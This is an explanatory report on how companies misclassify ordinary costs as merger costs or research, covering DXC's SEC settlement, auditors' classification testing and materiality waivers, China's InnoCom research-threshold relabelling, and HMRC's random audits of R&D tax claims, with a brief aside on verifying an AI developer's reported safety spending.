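The assistant controller responsible for external reporting questioned tens of millions of dollars of these costs each quarter during the year to March 2019. "I know I bring this up every quarter but it is concerning," the assistant controller wrote to the controller about the July to September figures, which included branding and $19 million of internal labour. In the same email, the assistant controller asked for a breakdown by project and an explanation of how the adjustments complied with SEC rules,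 but received neither.

DXC also surveyed managers each quarter, asking them to certify the financial reporting they were responsible for. In this sub-certification, the assistant controller recorded that supporting documents were missing and that the controller had agreed to require a thorough review. The next quarter, the assistant controller again questioned tens of millions of dollars, again got no explanation, and wrote on the form that investors relied heavily on these measures. In both quarters, the assistant controller completed the form after DXC had announced its earnings to investors and one day before the company filed its quarterly report.

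The assistant controller certified the reporting anyway, with comments, and correctly noted in the first of these forms that the problem would not affect the GAAP figures. That may help explain why the warnings had so little effect. If auditors look less closely when net income is unaffected, as McVay expected, a company's own managers may well do the same.

DXC improved the process for January to March 2019. The planning group sent its spreadsheets before the quarter ended and answered questions faster, but DXC still had no policy, and some of the answers were wrong or incomplete. The misleading account of the tax-credit project dates from this round. When the assistant controller asked about the data centre, he or she was told that the costs had already been approved as the integration of two facilities. The SEC called this answer "technically correct", but the answer left out the lease.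 There was no record of why the costs were first approved, so the only justification for them was the earlier approval.

### The size of the error

The SEC found that misclassified costs materially affected DXC's non-GAAP net income in three quarters. The table compares the SEC's figures with the after-tax amounts DXC published for the whole category.

| Quarter | Non-GAAP net income reported | Overstated by at least | All TSI costs, after tax | Overstatement as a share of TSI costs |
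|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2018 | $573 million | $29 million | $98 million | 30% |
| January to March 2019 | $589 million | $30 million | $66 million | 45% |
| April to June 2019 | $472 million | $24 million | $83 million | 29% |

About 30% to 45% of the amount DXC excluded from its earnings as deal costs should have been left in. McVay's figure of 27 cents per dollar of suitable special items is not far below this, though DXC is a single company that the SEC chose to pursue. The share was highest in the quarter in which DXC had improved its review.

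The overstatement was just over 5 per cent of reported non-GAAP net income in each of the three quarters. Accountants often use 5 per cent as an initial rule of thumb for whether an error is large enough to matter to investors, so the SEC may have left out quarters with smaller errors. The data centre costs alone ran for six quarters, and the three don't include October to December 2018, when the assistant controller raised the same objections. In July to September 2018, $29 million was worth about ten cents a share. The order doesn't establish whether DXC would have missed analysts' forecasts without that amount.

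### Negligence, not intent

The SEC charged DXC with violating two anti-fraud provisions of the Securities Act that require only negligence, as well as rules on reporting and internal controls. It did not find that anyone had set out to inflate earnings. The strict definition of classification shifting requires intent, so DXC's case falls just outside it.

A finding of negligence doesn't prove that everyone acted in good faith, because negligence is easier to establish than intent and the SEC reached these findings in a settlement. The controller also had written warnings for at least two quarters in a row, so it is hard to believe that nobody above the assistant controller knew about the problem. But those warnings were mostly about missing explanations, so a manager could have known that the paperwork was poor without knowing that the data centre lease was ending anyway.

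The claim that business units filled the category to improve their own results is also an inference, because the SEC describes that incentive but quotes nobody who acted on it. If carelessness were the only cause, some genuine merger costs should have been left in ordinary expenses, but every error in the SEC's order is an ordinary cost labelled as a merger cost. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators looking into overstated earnings have little reason to look for costs that a company failed to exclude. Still, the incentive explains the pattern without a plan, since each unit only had to propose its own doubtful costs and the planning group only had to approve them with few questions.

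### The settlement and the new definitions

DXC agreed to pay an $8 million penalty and to adopt a non-GAAP policy and controls within 120 days. Staff who knew both the policy and the SEC's reporting rules would have to approve each type of adjustment and document its classification. A committee would periodically check that the policy matched what DXC told investors. The assistant controller had been writing negative comments in sub-certifications since 2018, and DXC would now have to deal with such comments promptly. By the time of the agreement, the company had replaced nearly all of its senior executives and financial leadership from the period. It told CFO Dive that it "has resolved this legacy matter". In its results for the year to March 2023, DXC also excluded the $8 million from its adjusted earnings, but it did so on a separate line labelled "SEC matter", where readers could see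 it and add it back.

DXC had started rewriting its description of TSI costs well before the settlement. The November 2020 version was longer and broader. It covered the costs of exploring deals "whether or not announced or consummated", which would include the abandoned sales that the SEC later listed as misclassified under the old wording. The SEC objected that DXC's practice didn't match its description, and a company can fix that by changing the description. TSI costs rose at first, to $211 million for the six months to September 2020 from $158 million a year earlier, though DXC was also selling a business for $5 billion at the time and must have had genuine deal costs.

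DXC later narrowed the category. In August 2023 it limited TSI costs to those incurred within one year of a deal closing, except for the costs of related disputes (DXC Technology, 2023). By May 2026 it counted only third-party costs, which excluded internal labour (DXC Technology, 2026). TSI costs for the year to March 2026 were $3 million, less than a hundredth of the 2019 figure.

The narrower wording can't explain most of that fall, because the category was already down to $26 million in the year to March 2022, before DXC introduced either limit. The SEC's investigation may have made staff more careful, and the work of the 2017 merger was nearly over. Investors who later sued DXC alleged that it had cut these costs by putting off integration work, according to Robbins Geller's *DXC Technology Company Class Action Lawsuit*, a page by a law firm for investors. *DXC Technology Dodges Investor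 Suit Over Integration Issues* (Perera, 2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2025 because the investors had not adequately alleged any false statement.

The one-year limit would still have prevented much of the original problem. The merger closed in April 2017, so the limit would have stopped DXC from counting the data centre move as a merger cost in any of the three overstated quarters, whatever anyone believed about the lease. The third-party rule would have done less on its own, since outside consultants carried out the tax-credit project. Both limits also exclude some real merger costs, such as the salaries of employees who spend a second year combining two computer systems. But a reviewer checking tens of thousands of lines can look up a date or a supplier's name far more easily than the reason for a project.

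## How auditors test classification and why they correct less of it

An auditor examining a restructuring charge has much the same problem as the DXC staff who reviewed merger costs, since the right category often depends on why the company spent the money. The auditor has more leverage than DXC's assistant controller had, because a listed company needs an opinion that its accounts are free of material errors. But, as McVay expected, auditors may be less inclined to insist on correcting an error that leaves net income unchanged. The evidence that they correct fewer of these errors than others is indirect and comes mostly from general research on earnings management.

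### What the auditor has to establish

Each line in a company's accounts implies several claims by its managers, which auditors call assertions. A line of 60 for restructuring implies that the company incurred these costs, that they belong to this year, and that they are restructuring costs. A guide for exam candidates from ACCA, an international accountancy body, lists the assertions in the international standard ISA 315. One of them is classification, which means that the company has recorded transactions "in the proper accounts". ACCA's example of an error is a purchase of raw materials posted to repairs and maintenance. Another assertion, presentation, means that the company has grouped and described its transactions clearly.

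The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American listed companies. Its *AS 1105* includes proper classification in an assertion called presentation and disclosure. Under *AS 2810*, its standard on evaluating audit results, a difference in classification alone can be a misstatement. An auditor who finds ordinary advertising costs in a restructuring charge has therefore found an error, even if net income is correct.

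The auditor needs a rule for deciding which account is the proper one. Accounting standards sometimes provide it. For example, ACCA mentions the criteria in IAS 38 that research spending must meet before a company can classify it as development. Other categories leave more to judgement. *ISA (UK) 315* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, lists accounting principles open to differing interpretation among the matters that may create a significant risk of error.

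### Testing a restructuring charge

The hypothetical company described earlier moved 10 of ordinary costs into special items, raising them from 50 to 60. Suppose the 10 was advertising and the 60 is a single restructuring charge.

An auditor would probably begin by choosing entries from the restructuring account and tracing each one to an invoice or contract. The auditor would find nothing wrong by sampling the advertising account, because everything left in it is advertising. Sampling all the company's costs would be inefficient, because the misplaced 10 is only about 1 per cent of the 900 total.

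The advertising makes up a sixth of the value in the restructuring account. If the auditor draws 20 entries, with every dollar equally likely to be selected, the probability that at least one is advertising is about 97 per cent. If only 2.2 per cent of the charge were misclassified, which is McVay's average estimate for special items, the probability of drawing at least one misclassified entry would be about 36 per cent.

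The auditor also has to recognise the error. An advertising agency's invoice proves that the company owed money for a campaign, but it often doesn't show whether the campaign was meant to inform customers about factory closures or sell them the usual products. If only one in ten of the misclassified entries can be identified from the paperwork, the chance that 20 draws will expose the problem falls from 97 per cent to about 29 per cent. If none of the invoices shows what the spending was for, a larger sample won't help.

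Under PCAOB guidance, evidence from an independent source is generally more reliable than a company's own records, but it doesn't always show why the company incurred a cost. A removal firm's invoice for moving DXC's data centre would have been independent and genuine, but only the landlord's plans explained why the move was necessary. Contracts are often more useful than invoices because they describe the work. DXC's contract with its tax consultants, for example, contradicted the internal explanation for their fees.

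Similarly, time records can show that an employee charged 40 hours to a restructuring project, but not that the company would have saved the salary without the project. Some records exist only inside a computer system. The Financial Reporting Council gives the example of a telephone company, whose auditor typically has to test the controls over call data because there is nothing else to inspect. Such tests can show that a system counts hours or computing time accurately and assigns them to the right project code, but the total will still be wrong if a manager put the whole project in the wrong category at the start.

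Under PCAOB rules, an auditor can project errors from a representative sample onto the rest of the account, but not errors from entries hand-picked as suspicious. If 5 per cent of the sample's value turned out to be advertising, the auditor would estimate an error of 3 in the charge of 60, and would have to count that estimate, not just the misclassified invoices actually found.

Auditors can detect a shift by comparing accounts with earlier periods, without reading invoices. The company's core earnings rose from 15 to 16 per cent of sales, and its advertising account fell by 10. Auditors can see monthly figures for each account, so they can make much finer comparisons than McVay could with published accounts. But managers can credit the improvement to the restructuring itself, as McVay points out. They might also say they cut advertising during the restructuring.

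Under the PCAOB's AS 2810, auditors should corroborate management's explanations for significant unusual results. In this case, they could add up the advertising agency's bills for the year. If the total had not fallen, the company had not cut its advertising. This check works best in the year the shifting starts. A company that has moved 10 out of advertising every year has a steady advertising account and steady margins, so comparing one year with the next does not reveal the shifting.

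Auditors also look at large or late journal entries, which are adjustments staff make directly in the accounting records. AS 2810 lists last-minute adjustments that significantly affect results, and transactions recorded in the wrong category, among the matters that bear on the risk of fraud. An entry in January that moves 10 from December's advertising to restructuring should attract attention, but it proves only that someone changed the classification, and the new category might be the right one. If staff coded the invoices as restructuring when they arrived, no such entry exists.

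The remaining option is to ask the people who coded the cost. They may know about the lease or the sales campaign behind an invoice, and can tell the auditor which documents to ask for. But staff may only be repeating an earlier approval, as happened at DXC, and those who know the reason for a project may have a stake in how it is classified. Under the PCAOB's rules, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence. A wrong answer given confidently may not lead an auditor to reassess the risk of fraud the way vague or inconsistent answers can.

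### When the auditor can leave an error uncorrected

Auditors ask managers to correct every error they find except clearly trivial ones. If managers refuse, auditors must decide whether the remaining errors are material, meaning that they could reasonably influence someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors set a threshold for this when they plan their work. If the hypothetical company's auditor applied the 5 per cent rule of thumb to net income, the threshold would be 5, and the shift of 10 would be twice the threshold.

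The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the British text of the international standard ISA 450, allows an auditor to judge a classification error immaterial to the accounts as a whole even when it exceeds the materiality level used for other errors. Exceeding that level would be almost enough to make most other errors material.

This is narrower than it sounds. The standard's example is an error between two lines of the balance sheet that is small compared with both lines and affects neither the income statement nor any key ratio. The auditor must also consider the effect on individual lines, subtotals, ratios and loan conditions. A shift out of core expenses does affect the income statement, and its apparent size depends heavily on the line the auditor compares it with:

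| Line | Amount before the shift | Change caused by a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Core expenses | 850 | −1.2% |
| Core earnings | 150 | +6.7% |
| Special items | 50 | +20% |
| Net income | 100 | None |

An auditor who thinks mainly about net income may not see a classification error as worth disputing, but a reader who follows core earnings would probably disagree. Core earnings may not appear as a subtotal in the accounts, in which case the auditor has to know that investors calculate them. The Financial Reporting Council says that if revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are materially wrong even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves earnings unchanged.

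American guidance puts more weight on what readers care about. AS 2810 lists misclassification between recurring and non-recurring items as a factor in judging materiality. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the views of the regulator's staff and is not a formal rule, rejects relying only on a percentage threshold. It accepts 5 per cent as a first step, but says a smaller error may be material if, for example, it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or increases managers' pay. A shift of 4 would fall below the hypothetical auditor's threshold, but if analysts had forecast core earnings of 153, it would hide a missed forecast by raising the reported figure from 150 to 154.

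The SEC staff also warn auditors not to assume that small deliberate errors are immaterial, because managers who misstate a figure on purpose presumably think the difference will matter to investors. Even an immaterial error can be unlawful if managers made it intentionally, because American listed companies must keep books that are accurate in reasonable detail. In that case the auditor must make sure that the audit committee, the board members who oversee financial reporting, knows about it.

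A vague category weakens this protection. The bulletin allows for cases where "reasonable minds may differ" about the accounting, and managers can nearly always claim that about a doubtful restructuring cost. The auditor may suspect that they chose the category to meet a forecast, but would need evidence both of their intent and that the category was wrong.

### What auditors do with the attempts they notice

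The best-known evidence on auditors' decisions comes from a questionnaire reported in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002). In it, 253 auditors from one of the five largest accounting firms described 515 occasions on which they believed a client was trying to manage earnings. The researchers could therefore study managers' attempts separately from auditors' responses, which isn't possible with published accounts.

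Yim (2013) reports in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses* that the auditors required an adjustment in 44 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong, and in 21 per cent they thought the client had complied with GAAP. The remaining 18 per cent had other explanations, usually that the amount was immaterial. *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements* cites a similar figure from a 1997 study, in which auditors waived about half of material errors.

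The percentages cover all kinds of earnings management, so they don't give a correction rate for classification shifting. But each reason for inaction seems at least as likely to apply to it. An invoice may not prove the purpose of a cost, the category may have no clear definition, and the error doesn't change net income. Nelson and colleagues also found that auditors were more likely to require an adjustment when an attempt increased the current year's income, when they considered it material, and when the client was small. Classification shifting doesn't meet the first condition, because it leaves net income unchanged.

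Auditors were less likely to adjust attempts to manage earnings when managers had structured them around a precise standard, or when the standard was imprecise and the attempts involved no such structuring. DXC's later rule that only third-party costs count as deal costs shows how structuring might work. A company with that rule could hire contractors for work its employees would otherwise have done, and the auditor would find genuine third-party invoices.

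These were also only the attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, and auditors may have forgotten cases in which they gave way. The 44 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the share of all attempts that auditors correct.

Insisting on a correction costs the auditor something too. Yim describes negotiations that can take weeks or months, and auditors who worry about losing the client. His model reduces the decision to a comparison between X, the cost of insisting, and L, the liability the auditor can expect from tolerating a manipulation of size a:

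L = ka²/2

Here k sets how quickly the liability grows. The auditor insists only if X is no greater than L, so it tolerates any manipulation smaller than √(2X/k). Yim did not model classification shifting, but the formula might apply to it. If investors and courts care less about an error that doesn't change net income, k is smaller. If k fell to a quarter of its usual value, the largest manipulation the auditor tolerates would double. Yim also assumes that a company caught in borderline misreporting usually just has to reverse it, so managers lose little by trying.

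In an experiment on a related question, Suh and co-authors asked 73 chief audit executives and their deputies how much of an error the company should correct. They were more willing to waive an error in a disclosure than one in an amount recognised in the accounts, which suggests that where an error appears affects how seriously people take it. However, the participants were internal auditors, who work for the company, and a misclassified cost is still a recognised amount.

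Messier and Schmidt (2018) studied errors that offset each other, as the two halves of a classification shift do. Without pressure from the client, experienced auditors were more likely than others to correct the errors in full. Under pressure, they were more likely to waive them. But auditors under pressure were most willing to deny a bonus when the errors were large and in different accounts. Classification shifting also puts its errors in different accounts, so this result gives some reason to doubt that auditors treat it as harmless.

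### Do better audits reduce shifting?

Another group of researchers looks for less shifting at companies with stronger audits. Usman, Ezeani and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of audit characteristics, audit fees on classification shifting*, used 820 firm-years from large German companies between 2010 and 2019. They found less shifting where audit fees were relatively high, which they interpret as a sign of more thorough work. Usman, Nwachukwu and colleagues (2023), in *Audit quality and classification shifting*, extended the research to Britain, with 2,110 firm-years from both countries over the same ten years. The studies report these relations between audit committees and shifting:

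| Feature of the audit committee | Germany, 2022 study | Germany, 2023 study | Britain, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial expertise | Less shifting | Less shifting | Less shifting |
| More meetings | Less shifting | No effect | Less shifting |
| Larger committee | No effect | More shifting | No effect |
| Female members | Not tested | Less shifting | Less shifting |

The two German columns cover the same country and decade and share several authors, yet they agree only on financial expertise. That result is also the most plausible, because someone who can read accounts is more likely to question an inflated restructuring charge, whereas extra meetings needn't lead anyone to look at one. The disagreement over meetings and size suggests that those results depend on the sample or the method.

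American research on fees found the opposite relation to the one in the German study. Dao, Xu and Pham (2021) found that companies with more classification shifting paid higher audit fees. Their auditors also took longer to report, modified their opinions more often and were more likely to resign. An earlier version of the paper, *Auditors' Response to Classification Shifting*, found the same for fees, delays and opinions in a sample of companies matched on similar characteristics.

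Both results could be true. A higher fee may pay for extra work that discourages shifting, but auditors may also charge more when they distrust a client. An investor can therefore infer little from a high fee alone about whether a company has misclassified costs. The American results are some evidence that auditors notice shifting. Dao and colleagues also found that shifting was associated with a higher likelihood of misstatements and later restatements, so auditors who were wary of these clients may have had good reason. Or they may have been reacting to the restructurings themselves, which make an audit harder and riskier even when the company classifies every cost correctly.

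None of this research observes misclassified invoices. The 2022 German study uses McVay's model to predict core earnings, then tests whether the relation between unexpected core earnings and special items is weaker at companies with, for example, more financial experts. If large, stable companies attract more experts and the model predicts their earnings more accurately, the relation could look weaker even if those companies classify costs no differently. The objection about accruals also applies. Germany is also a small market for this method. The 820 firm-years average 82 companies a year, enough for at most five industries of the size McVay required.

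Another drawback of published accounts is that they have already been audited, so less shifting in them might mean that the auditor corrected it or that managers never tried it. To measure shifting without a model, someone would have to examine the records of randomly chosen companies, as tax authorities do with some claims for research tax relief.

### Figures outside the audit opinion

The audit opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, but normally not other figures a company publishes, such as DXC's adjusted earnings. DXC's GAAP accounts kept the disputed costs in ordinary expenses, so its auditor had no classification error to correct in them.

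Auditors have to read other information that a company publishes in the same document as its audited accounts, such as management's discussion of the year in an annual report. Under AS 2710 of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, an American auditor considers whether this information is materially inconsistent with the accounts, but doesn't have to test it as thoroughly as the accounts. The international standard, ISA 720, also asks auditors to consider whether it conflicts with what they learned during the audit.

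This reading can catch a figure that doesn't match the accounts, but DXC's figure matched. An auditor who had seen the landlord's plans while checking leases might have recognised the data centre as a problem, but only if the reconciliation had listed it separately.

Under ISA 450, an auditor may treat even a small error in the accounts as material if it affects other information that investors are likely to use. This offers some indirect help, but only when the accounts themselves contain an error. A company can put correctly recorded costs in a misleading category of its own making without misstating the accounts.

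An AI developer's safety share would fall largely outside these checks. If the developer published it in a blog post, the auditor would normally have no duty to read it. If the figure appeared in the annual report, the auditor could check total research spending against the accounts, but not the safety spending. A share measured in compute would be even harder to check, because the accounts record what computing capacity cost but not what each training run was for. The developer could pay for a separate examination of the figure, but the auditor would need a written definition of safety work to test it against.

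## Ordinary expenses reported as research: tax relief in China and Britain

Tax relief for research may lead companies to do more of it, or to relabel ordinary spending as research. Tax authorities can measure relabelling better than McVay could, because they receive detailed returns and can demand a company's records. Economists found signs of relabelling in the tax returns of Chinese manufacturers, and Britain's tax authority audited randomly chosen claims.

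### China's research threshold

Chinese companies normally pay corporate income tax at 25 per cent. Under a programme called InnoCom, high-tech companies pay 15 per cent if their research spending reaches a set share of sales. Before 2008, that share was 5 per cent for every company. In 2008, China changed it to 6 per cent for companies with annual sales under 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4 per cent for those with sales between 50 and 200 million yuan, and 3 per cent for larger ones. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied how manufacturers responded to the new thresholds.

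Among other conditions, 30 per cent of the workforce had to have a college degree, and 60 per cent of sales had to come from high-tech products. Companies also had to apply, pass a special audit and have met the conditions for the previous three years. Chen and colleagues thought that companies could easily influence what counted as a high-tech product, and that officials would struggle to verify who worked there.

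The lower rate applies to a company's whole profit, so a small increase in reported research can bring a large tax cut. Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 million yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 25 million, which leaves it 5 million short of the 3 per cent threshold. The table shows its options in millions of yuan, ignoring the other conditions and any later benefit from the research.

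| | Stays below the threshold | Spends 5 more on research | Relabels 5 of other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported research | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit before tax | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Tax | 25 | 14.25 | 15 |
| Profit after tax | 75 | 80.75 | 85 |

In this example, the tax cut immediately covers the cost of real research, but relabelling leaves the company with more money. A company that spends only 5 million on research would have 63.75 million left after tax if it did another 25 million of real research, which is less than if it did nothing. To get the tax cut by relabelling alone, it would have to pass off 25 of its 30 million as research, which an auditor might well notice. Any rule that rewards reaching a minimum share, such as the one for American health insurers, creates a similar temptation for companies just below the minimum.

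### Bunching above the threshold

Chen and colleagues had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, of which about 8 per cent reported any research. Unusually many companies reported research shares at or just above 3, 4 and 6 per cent, a pattern economists call bunching. Without the tax cut, the number of companies should decline smoothly as the research share rises.

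Before 2008 companies bunched only at 5 per cent, and from 2008 each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies didn't bunch at all before 2008, when they paid low tax rates anyway. After the government abolished their special rates, they started to bunch at 3 per cent. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the tax rule.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues estimated how many companies would have reported each research share if there had been no threshold. They sorted companies into narrow bins by research share and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each bin:

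cⱼ = Σₖ βₖ(dⱼ)ᵏ + γⱼ·1[d⁻ ≤ dⱼ ≤ d⁺] + νⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of companies in bin j, dⱼ is their research share, and the first term is a polynomial that describes the curve. The second term applies only between d⁻ and d⁺, the range in which companies might have responded to the tax cut. It stops the bins in that range from influencing the curve, so the curve is fitted only to companies outside it. The method assumes that the programme didn't affect those companies. The range must be wide enough for the number of companies missing below the threshold to match the number of extra ones above it. For large companies, the range started at about 0.9 per cent of sales.

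Comparing the actual distribution with the curve gives the rise in average reported research within the range. As a check, Chen and colleagues applied the method to large foreign-owned companies before 2008, as if they faced a threshold, and found a small negative effect.

| Annual sales (yuan) | Threshold | Rise in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
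|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

These averages include many companies that didn't respond. Among large companies that could have raised their reported research to the threshold, 50 to 64 per cent stayed below it, probably because of the programme's other conditions.

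Bunching shows that a rule has changed what companies report, but not whether they did more research. Analysing it also requires enough companies to form a smooth distribution. A regulator supervising five companies could notice that all five had reported figures just above a minimum, but couldn't estimate what they would have reported without the rule.

### The matching drop in administrative expenses

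Under Chinese accounting rules, research is a subcategory of administrative expenses, which also include office salaries, travel and equipment. Tax officials and company executives told Chen and colleagues that the expenses relabelled as research most likely came from these other administrative expenses. Inventing expenses would be harder, because the tax authority keeps suppliers' invoices for value-added tax. It is much easier to put a real cost with a genuine invoice in the wrong category, as happened at DXC.

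The last column of the table supports this. Companies just above the threshold had lower non-research administrative expenses, relative to sales, than companies just below it. For large companies the gap was 0.8 per cent of sales, or about 26 per cent of the research they needed to report. The researchers found no such drop when they tested the threshold of a different size group, and no sign that companies had shifted other kinds of expenses.

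Companies could also have raised their research share by understating sales, but average sales didn't fall at the thresholds. Companies also didn't overstate sales to qualify for the lower threshold of a larger size group. Unexpectedly high sales could still give a company a reason to relabel expenses, since they lower its research share even if it did all the research it planned.

The drop alone does not prove relabelling. A company might really have cut its office costs to pay for research. Or it might have recorded research carelessly until a tax cut gave it a reason to do so properly, in which case the new figure is the accurate one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Researchers can't tell an honest correction from relabelling by looking at tax returns, because both move costs from administration to research.

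### From the drop to 24.2 per cent

Companies that choose to join the programme differ from those that don't, so the researchers could not assume that the programme caused the drop. They built a model in which each company decides whether to reach the threshold and how much of its reported increase in research spending should be real. The model covers only large companies, which did more than 80 per cent of the research.

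In the model, real research costs money now and makes the company more productive later. Companies also differ in how costly it is for them to expand research and to obtain certification. Relabelling saves the cost of research but carries a risk of punishment. If δ is the relabelled share of reported research, the expected cost of relabelling per yuan reported is:

(exp(ηδ) − 1)/η

The researchers estimated η, which sets how quickly this cost rises, at about 6.8. At that value, relabelling one more yuan costs about twice as much when 10 per cent of a company's reported research is already relabelled as when none is, and about fifteen times as much when 40 per cent is.

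Chen and colleagues simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted five parameters until the simulated companies resembled the real ones in research shares, productivity and the drop in administrative expenses. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. The share was higher where real research was harder to expand. In the model, only companies raising their reported research to reach the threshold have a reason to relabel, so these figures describe those companies, not all Chinese companies that report research.

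The result depends on several assumptions. The researchers chose the mathematical form of the relabelling cost, took customers' price sensitivity from other research, and assumed particular distributions for the costs that vary between companies. They changed many of these assumptions and got similar answers.

The interpretation of the drop in administrative expenses matters more. By the researchers' analysis, the drop has by far the largest influence on η, which helps explain why the model's estimate of 24.2 per cent is close to the simple ratio of 26 per cent. They also tried assuming that a quarter of the drop was a real change rather than relabelling, and this made little difference to their other estimates. But they didn't report the effect of assuming a half or more. The 24.2 per cent is a good estimate of relabelling if nearly all of the drop was relabelling, but it is too high if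 many companies were correcting their records.

### Why real research also rose

Although about a quarter of reported research was relabelled spending, in the model the median company that responded to the programme still did 16.4 per cent more real research than it would have otherwise. Most companies combine relabelling with real research because each further yuan of relabelling is riskier than the last. The lower tax rate also lets them keep more of the profits that research brings, and a company that does more real research needs to relabel less, which makes it less likely to be punished.

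Productivity data also suggest that some of the reported research was real, since relabelling an office salary as research should not make a company more productive. Chen and colleagues compared actual productivity with an estimate of what it would have been without the threshold, and found that the programme raised it by 1.2 per cent between 2009 and 2011. That average covers all the large companies that could have responded, including those that did not. This approach doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about costs, but it does assume that the programme affected productivity growth only through real research. Companies could also have spent their tax savings on better machines, so research may not explain the whole increase.

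### When a threshold beats a tax credit

Economists usually prefer a tax credit in proportion to research spending, because a threshold gives companies no reason to do more once they have passed it, and none to companies too far below it. Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with a simplified version of the American credit, which pays 20 per cent of research spending above a base amount. They assumed that the base equals D₀, the research a company would have done anyway. If D is its real research under the credit, t the tax rate and τ the rate of the credit, the government's cost per yuan of additional real research is:

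(1 − t)τ × [1 + δ/(1 − δ) × D/(D − D₀)]

With no relabelling, this comes to 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.15 yuan. If the credit induces a company to raise its research from 100 to 105, and 24 per cent of what it reports is relabelled, it reports about 138. It then collects the credit on 38 more than before, although only 5 of that is new research. Each additional yuan of real research now costs the government about 1.14 yuan. This cost rises as the real increase gets smaller, because the company can relabel expenses in proportion to all of its research, not just the new part.

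The researchers' simulations gave the following ratios of lost tax to additional real research:

| Policy | Relabelled share of reported research | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional credit | None | 0.15 |
| InnoCom threshold | 24.2% | 2.5 |
| Proportional credit | 13.85% | 2.5 |
| Proportional credit | 24% | 4.13 |

A credit is therefore much better value than the threshold if the government can prevent relabelling, but worse if it can't. The threshold's advantage is mainly that it is easier to enforce. Only companies that apply for InnoCom get the tax cut, and officials audit them. Every company that does any research can claim a credit, so the same number of officials must check far more claims, which makes relabelling less risky.

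However, the researchers did not observe a Chinese credit. At the relabelling cost they estimated for InnoCom (η), companies would not relabel under a credit at all. They assumed that enforcement would weaken and lowered the cost until relabelling reached 24 per cent. This assumption is sensible, but the comparison shows only what would happen if enforcement weakened that much, not that it would.

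In the simulations, a lower threshold or a larger tax cut attracted companies with poorer research opportunities, which relabelled more. At a 6 per cent threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. Larger tax cuts also produced more real research.

### Britain's legal definition

Britain gives relief in proportion to research spending, so many companies can claim, and the definition of research affects how much relief each one gets. Government Guidelines modify the definition used in accounting practice. *CIRD81910* (2023), published by the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, reproduces the Guidelines, under which a research project must aim for a scientific or technological advance. *The Research and Development (Prescribed Activities) Regulations 2023* give the Guidelines legal force. An activity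 counts as research if, and only if, the Guidelines treat it as research, so a company can't rely on the everyday meaning of the word.

The accountancy firm Hillier Hopkins' *Tax relief for R&D* (2021) explains that the advance must be in overall knowledge or capability, not just the company's own. A retailer that builds its first online shop with well-known tools learns a great deal without adding to knowledge in the field. The work must also contribute directly to the advance by resolving a scientific or technological uncertainty, although some indirect activities qualify too.

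A competent professional in the field is supposed to judge whether a project meets the test. If such a person could easily have worked out the answer, there was no real uncertainty (HMRC, 2023). A reviewer of DXC's merger costs had to know why the company had spent the money, whereas experts outside a company can check whether engineers in the field already knew how to do something. But a tax officer may not be such an expert, and the company usually chooses the professional who supports its claim.

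The British definition draws on an international standard, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote the first edition after a meeting of experts in Frascati, Italy, in 1963. The manual was meant to make research statistics comparable between countries, not to decide who gets money. It covers basic research, applied research and experimental development. To count as any of these, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible, meaning that others could use or repeat the results.

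The hardest boundary to draw is between experimental development and ordinary product development. The Estonian Research Council's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) describes product development as the whole process from first idea to market, with experimental development as one possible stage. A carmaker testing whether a technology will work in a new model may be in that stage. The stage ends when the work no longer meets the five criteria, even if the same engineers keep working on the same car. A company that charges the whole project to research has therefore included some ordinary costs, and its payslips don't show when experimental development ended. HMRC lists the beginning and end of a project among the things companies commonly get wrong.

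### What the random audits found

HMRC first estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6 per cent of research tax relief in 2020–21. It then selected 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies at random, and compliance officers audited each one in full. With 97 per cent of the audits finished, HMRC raised its estimate to 16.7 per cent, or £1.13 billion. Its estimate for the smaller companies' scheme rose from 5.5 to 24.4 per cent.

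The last figure is almost the same as the Chinese 24.2 per cent only by coincidence. The Chinese figure is a modelled share of the research spending reported by large companies that raised it to reach a threshold. The British figure is the share of relief that smaller companies should not have received, whatever the reason, according to officers who examined their claims.

About half of the claims contained an error. HMRC officers disallowed the whole claim in a quarter of the cases they examined because the company had done no qualifying research, although they had no specific indication of fraud. In another 19 per cent, the company had done some research but claimed too much for it. Only 2 per cent involved what HMRC called a technical misinterpretation of the law. So most errors were not borderline judgements about where development ends, though a company that believed its routine work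 was research had presumably misunderstood the definition too.

Officers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 per cent of claims. To call a claim fraudulent, they needed evidence that the claimant meant to mislead, which is hard to get from a file. As with DXC's merger costs, nobody proved that the errors in the other claims were deliberate, but they cost the government just as much.

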